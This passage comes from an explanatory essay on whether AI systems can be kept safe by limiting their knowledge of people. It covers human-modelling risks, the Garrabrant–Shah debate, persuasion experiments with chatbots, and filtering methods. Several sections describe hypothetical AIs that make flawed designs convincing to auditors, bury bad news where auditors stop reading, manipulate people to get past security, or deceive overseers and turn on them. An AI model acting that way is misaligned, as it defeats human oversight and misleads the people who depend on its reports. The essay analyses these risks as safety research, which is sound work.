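The players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule this out. The researchers made that comparison with earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions.

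In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice a queen several moves later. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the players found this kind of combination unnatural. A concept can therefore be missing from human practice even though people can learn it from enough examples.

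Schut and colleagues point out that describing a new concept in ordinary words will make it resemble an old one, so a truly new concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a more general case for new words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and propose new words both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines. The words should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they created one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes them more varied. People already had words for both ideas, so the demonstration doesn't cover the harder job of naming a concept only the machine has learned.

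A task language could also include such words. A name for AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre would contain information about chess but hardly any about the people using the name. But those people would find it harder to check a request that used the name than one that mentioned only queens and pawns.

### Bottles, birds and bats

Comparing human languages and cultures provides another test. People everywhere have similar eyes, hands and bodily needs, so agreement between them is weak evidence about what a very different learner would do. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that even similar learners don't have to form the same categories.

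*From Tokens to Thoughts* quotes the linguist William Croft, who held that categories may vary between languages but map onto a conceptual space that all people share. Barbara Malt and colleagues found something like this in 1999 with sixty bottles, jars and other containers. Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese grouped them quite differently by name, but much more alike when sorting them by similarity. A task language with the word "bottle" would therefore reflect the naming habits of English speakers, even if its users all saw the same resemblances.

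Names for living things vary less, at least at the level of species. The ornithologist Ernst Mayr, who collected birds in the mountains of New Guinea in 1928, distinguished 137 species there and found that the local people had 136 names for them. Names for broader groups vary more. In 1967 the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer described how the Kalam, who also live in New Guinea, use the word "yakt" for flying birds and bats but not for the cassowary, a large flightless bird. A machine that had learned to tell species apart could count the cassowaries in a valley for either an English speaker or a Kalam hunter, but to count all the birds it would also need to know which of them was asking.

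## Whether general human concepts carry the risks of models of particular people

A machine that counts birds for a Kalam hunter needs the Kalam definition of "yakt", which seems harmless, but a detailed model of the hunter's own beliefs and habits could let it mislead him. Information about general psychology, or how people tend to think and behave, carries a risk somewhere between the two.

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives six reasons to be wary of AI that models people. Kumar and Garrabrant treat human models as a single category, but the dangers they describe depend on very different amounts of information about people.

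### What each danger needs

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. Suppose engineers ask an AI to design a transit system, run it on data from an imaginary city and look over the results. If the AI has no information about people, it can't aim for a design that looks good to them, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it does model people, it may have found a design that pleases the engineers but works badly. They compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

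Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 designs are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 27 good designs and 7 bad ones, so 79% of the approved designs are good. If the AI makes bad designs convincing enough that the engineers approve 80% of them, they approve 27 good designs and 56 bad ones, and that share falls to 33%.

General knowledge of psychology is enough for a machine to mislead its auditors, since most people are inclined to trust a confident summary and a tidy diagram. A model of its particular auditors might make the problem worse. The word "cup" wouldn't add to the problem, but "clean" could, depending on how the machine learned it. If a robot learned the word from people's ratings of photographs, it learned what looks clean to people in a photograph, which is a small model of its auditors. It would have no such model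 if it relied on a dirt sensor instead.

Leaving out human models solves only part of the problem. Engineers who reject flawed designs and then adjust the system will gradually select for flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when someone audits the system.

Their next worry is that a programmer might get a plus or minus sign wrong, so that an AI works against its intended goal. The result could be terrible if the goal is to satisfy human preferences, but not much would happen if it is to solve abstract puzzles. A general concept can be enough to cause harm this way, even without any model of human psychology. When Urbina and colleagues deliberately reversed the sign on predicted toxicity, their drug-design software generated designs for nerve agents. A concept like "cup" is safer than "toxic" because people care much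 less about cups than about poison.

Kumar and Garrabrant also call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. A system that can predict which mistakes people make could use those predictions to hide its activities or get past security. Such predictions require knowledge of psychology, but it could be knowledge that applies to everyone.

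Threats are different because they depend on an AI's goals, not on how well it predicts behaviour. If those goals include people's welfare, someone who wants something from the AI can threaten to hurt people unless it cooperates. Such a threat could work on an AI that knew nothing about psychology if its only goal was that nobody got hurt, but it would not work on an AI that understood people very well and did not care about anyone's welfare.

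"Mind crime" is Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating minds that exist inside a computer. A detailed enough simulation of a frightened person might itself be frightened. This risk depends on how detailed the model is, not on whether the person is real. A list of one customer's favourite films describes a particular person and presumably feels nothing, while a full simulation of an imaginary, average person might suffer.

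The last danger is that an AI that has to predict people's plans might develop a component that makes its own plans. It could get such a component from a general model of goal-directed reasoning, but not from a list of household objects. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

### The exchange between Garrabrant and Shah

None of these dangers strictly requires a model of a particular person, so it is important to know how much general modelling of humans is too much. Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah discussed this question in 2021, two years after the essay.

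Garrabrant said he still thought that a system that models people could easily start manipulating them, but his main concern was now that overseers couldn't tell modeling from manipulation. On this view, a ban on all thoughts about people is attractive because it would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

Shah objected to treating human modelling as something a system either does or doesn't do. He suggested a scale from 0 to 10, where a system's position depends mainly on its task. An AI that sells things would be high on the scale, and one that does physics would be low. Nothing useful would be at zero, because a system always needs some information about human preferences to do what people want. Judging a system's reasoning as well as its results would move it up the scale. Shah guessed that this might mean ten times as much information about people for physics, a number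 he admitted making up, but only 1% more for sales or marketing.

They also described human modelling in terms of mutual information, the average number of bits that learning one thing gives you about another. Suppose half of all auditors trust graphs and half trust customers' testimonials. If an AI always fills its reports with whatever its auditor trusts, anyone who sees a report can work out which kind of auditor it was for, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits if the AI gets this right 90% of the time, and to zero if it gets it right only half the time.

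Suppose every auditor stops reading after the first page, and the AI puts all the bad news on the second. This could do far more harm than a well-chosen graph, but it would not add to the mutual information between the report and the auditor, because the report would be the same whoever read it. To detect it, we would have to compare human auditors with other possible auditors, some of whom read to the end. A measure that compares only individual people can therefore detect models of particular people but miss the most useful parts of general psychology.

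Mutual information can also be too sensitive. In the discussion afterwards, Donald Hobson pointed out that a system could share information with people just because both had information about physics. He wanted to subtract such background facts. Garrabrant agreed that he hadn't meant mutual information as the actual test, and said the right concept, perhaps a "logical" version of it, didn't exist yet.

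For task languages, Shah's scale seems more useful than a total ban. A word like "cup" moves a system very slightly up the scale and doesn't make Garrabrant's problem of oversight any harder, since reasoning about cups doesn't resemble manipulation. "Promise" is more of a problem, because a system that works out whether a supplier will keep a promise is already reasoning about someone's intentions, and an overseer would have to decide whether that reasoning was innocent.

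### Whether information about the individual adds danger

Some persuasion experiments test part of the danger of manipulation by comparing a chatbot that has information about its listener with one that doesn't.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The debates lasted ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. In half of them, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table gives the change in the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent's side, compared with debates against a person who received none of this information. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

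| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Baseline | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly did better than the baseline. Salvi and colleagues first reported that it also did significantly better than GPT-4 without personal data, which is the comparison that matters here. In September 2026, they withdrew that result in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) because of a calculation error. They now put the advantage at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the personal data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

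Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained the model further on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
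- They used a second model, which had all the same information, to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence did more, increasing the average shift from 8.34 points to 10.60. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions.

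Since the correction, the two studies hardly conflict. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 people in each GPT-4 condition, far too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the larger study. They also told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered more. The models in the larger study averaged seven turns. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, which leaves less for personalisation to add. People who talk for nine minutes also reveal a good deal about themselves, even to a model that starts without any personal data. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tests them.

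Other results on personalisation are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports 33 tests of messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles. The effect was in the expected direction in 30 of them and statistically significant in 20. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals that assumed the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones. A persuader may therefore do better with no model of someone than with a bad one. Part of the disagreement may arise because "personalisation" has several meanings. As *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) explains, tailoring can mean telling people that a message is meant for them, giving them feedback about themselves, or matching the content to whatever influences their behaviour.

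#### Heartbeats, habits and petitions

Live data about someone's body might be more useful for persuading them than a form they once filled in. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. The chatbot received these measurements in half of the conversations. Before learning this, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without. Across all the conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

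However, whenever Wei and colleagues withheld the measurements, they also removed an instruction to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. That instruction alone might have made the chatbot more persuasive. The study was also very small.

Longer acquaintance between assistant and user had surprisingly little effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built assistant, and asked those who already used AI to bring over their preferences from their old one. After four weeks, some participants' assistants began quietly arguing against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it came up naturally. Over eight weeks this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had a single, openly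 persuasive conversation.

The assistant never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them was only about 0.057 standard deviations. Lack of opportunity therefore seems to have been a major obstacle, but the experiment can't show how much the assistant gained from having information about its users.

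In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships for five days with a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations, a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, or neither. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation had some effect on how they sought advice and shared information, which is worth watching because people who share more give a system more information with which to model them.

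Most of these researchers measured opinions or feelings, not actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to do something, such as sign a real petition. In the second of their two experiments, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. They compared eight strategies, and the one that relied on facts about the issue was the least effective, raising the share by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. These techniques depend on how people in general make decisions, so a persuader can use them on a stranger.

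The evidence so far suggests that an AI's persuasive power comes mostly from information about the topic and general knowledge of human psychology, and that information about the individual usually adds a little. But all the chatbots tested had learned from human writing, so the experiments can't show how persuasive a machine would be without that general knowledge of psychology.

The persuasive effect of dense information is a problem for attempts to make AI safe by leaving people out of it, because a machine can produce many claims without knowing any psychology. The claims don't all have to be true. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. An AI that designs reactors could overwhelm its auditors with technical detail in the same way, especially if engineers kept choosing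 the versions whose reports they found convincing.

### Removing information during training

Even if designers decide that general psychology is what they need to leave out, they still need a way to do it. An idea from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, uses two neural networks. One does a task, such as chemistry inside a sealed box. The other, the adversary, reads the first network's internal activity and tries to predict facts about the world outside the box. Training adjusts the first network to make this quantity as small as possible:

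```
task error − λ × adversary's error
```

λ sets how much the censorship matters compared with the task. If λ is 0.5, the task error is 2 and the adversary's error is 1, the result is 1.5. A change that raises the task error to 2.2 and the adversary's error to 3 lowers the result to 0.7, so training favours it even though the network gets slightly worse at chemistry. The proposal would penalise only information about the outside world that is not already in a simple model known to be safe.

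One objection in the online discussion of the idea was that the adversary needs a precise definition of what is outside the domain, because the network can keep any dangerous information that the definition misses. One commenter suggested censoring everything except information about a permitted subject, but noted that the examples chosen to define that subject could make it too narrow or too broad. Another commenter accepted that the method wouldn't stop an extremely capable system and would only make learning about anything outside the domain less rewarding.

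An adversary's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. In 2018 Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg used this kind of training to try to remove authors' demographic traits from a network's representations of tweets. By the end the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier they trained afterwards could still recover the traits much of the time.

Human categories also contain information about people. The size of a cup and the shape of its handle, for example, contain information about hands. An adversary trained to detect facts about hands would therefore penalise a network for having a good category of cups. Designers would have to decide which facts about people a task is allowed to include.

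### Removing subjects from the training data

Filtering is simpler, because it keeps a model from learning about a subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering made the models do badly on questions about this biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. The models remained resistant to learning the missing material even when the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it.

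In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from language models while trying to keep knowledge of biology. They hid individual tokens in the training data rather than discarding whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered model scored about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in biology. The effect grew with model size, although the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

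These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an AI that lacks knowledge of a particular subject, even one closely related to a subject it needs. But people are much harder to filter out than medicine. A word like "pathogen" is a good sign that a document is about disease, whereas clues to what people want and believe turn up in recipes, contracts, novels and safety warnings. A filter that caught them all might remove most English text. Removing names, addresses and other details of particular people would be easier, but the persuasion experiments suggest that this would remove the less important part of the danger.

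O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Users of a task language have to give the system its tasks through a similar channel. Even if designers removed information about people from the training data, the system could still use whatever the vocabulary and the users' descriptions revealed about them.

### Rebuilding a psychology by inference

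A capable system might also infer a lot from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. These phrases were easy to overlook, but they were in the data, so GPT-2 didn't deduce French from English.

A vocabulary of household objects contains some information about human bodies. From the heights of chairs and the temperatures of food, a system could infer roughly how large people are and what they can safely eat. It could learn more about minds from the concept of a promise, since people would have little use for promises if they could always rely on each other. But it would need evidence about people to learn that auditors tend to stop reading after the first page, because nobody could deduce that from physics or the definition of a promise.

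It takes far less information to identify a person than to predict what they are like. About 33 bits are enough to distinguish one person from the other eight billion alive. A machine that knows someone's name, age and political party can fill in the rest with little further information, but only if it already has a general model of human psychology. Otherwise it would have no information about what those facts imply. Salvi and colleagues point to research in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from people's Facebook likes, messages and posts. Such inferences work because the systems have data about many other people with similar likes and posts.

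A system can also learn about its auditors from their verdicts. Each approval or rejection of a design can give it up to 1 bit of information about the auditor, so a thousand verdicts could provide up to 1,000 bits about what impresses auditors. An independent audit is supposed to keep this information from the system. If designers removed every human word from a task language but let the system learn from these verdicts, they would leave a more dangerous source of information in place.

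Shah expected the protection to weaken as systems became more capable. He mostly accepted that an AI somewhat smarter than people, if it worked on science and had no model of humans, would be unable to deceive its overseers and then turn on them. But he thought a far more capable one might want resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on this approach forever.

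Someone else in the discussion suggested that an AI able to reason about agents in general might attack whoever was running its computer without ever discovering that they were human. Garrabrant found such reasoning frightening, though less so than reasoning about people, and didn't know whether a very powerful system could do without it. Shah thought that anyone trying to restrict what an AI thinks about should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. That would be difficult to do by restricting the vocabulary of a task language, because a system could learn game theory from mathematics without any words for human things.
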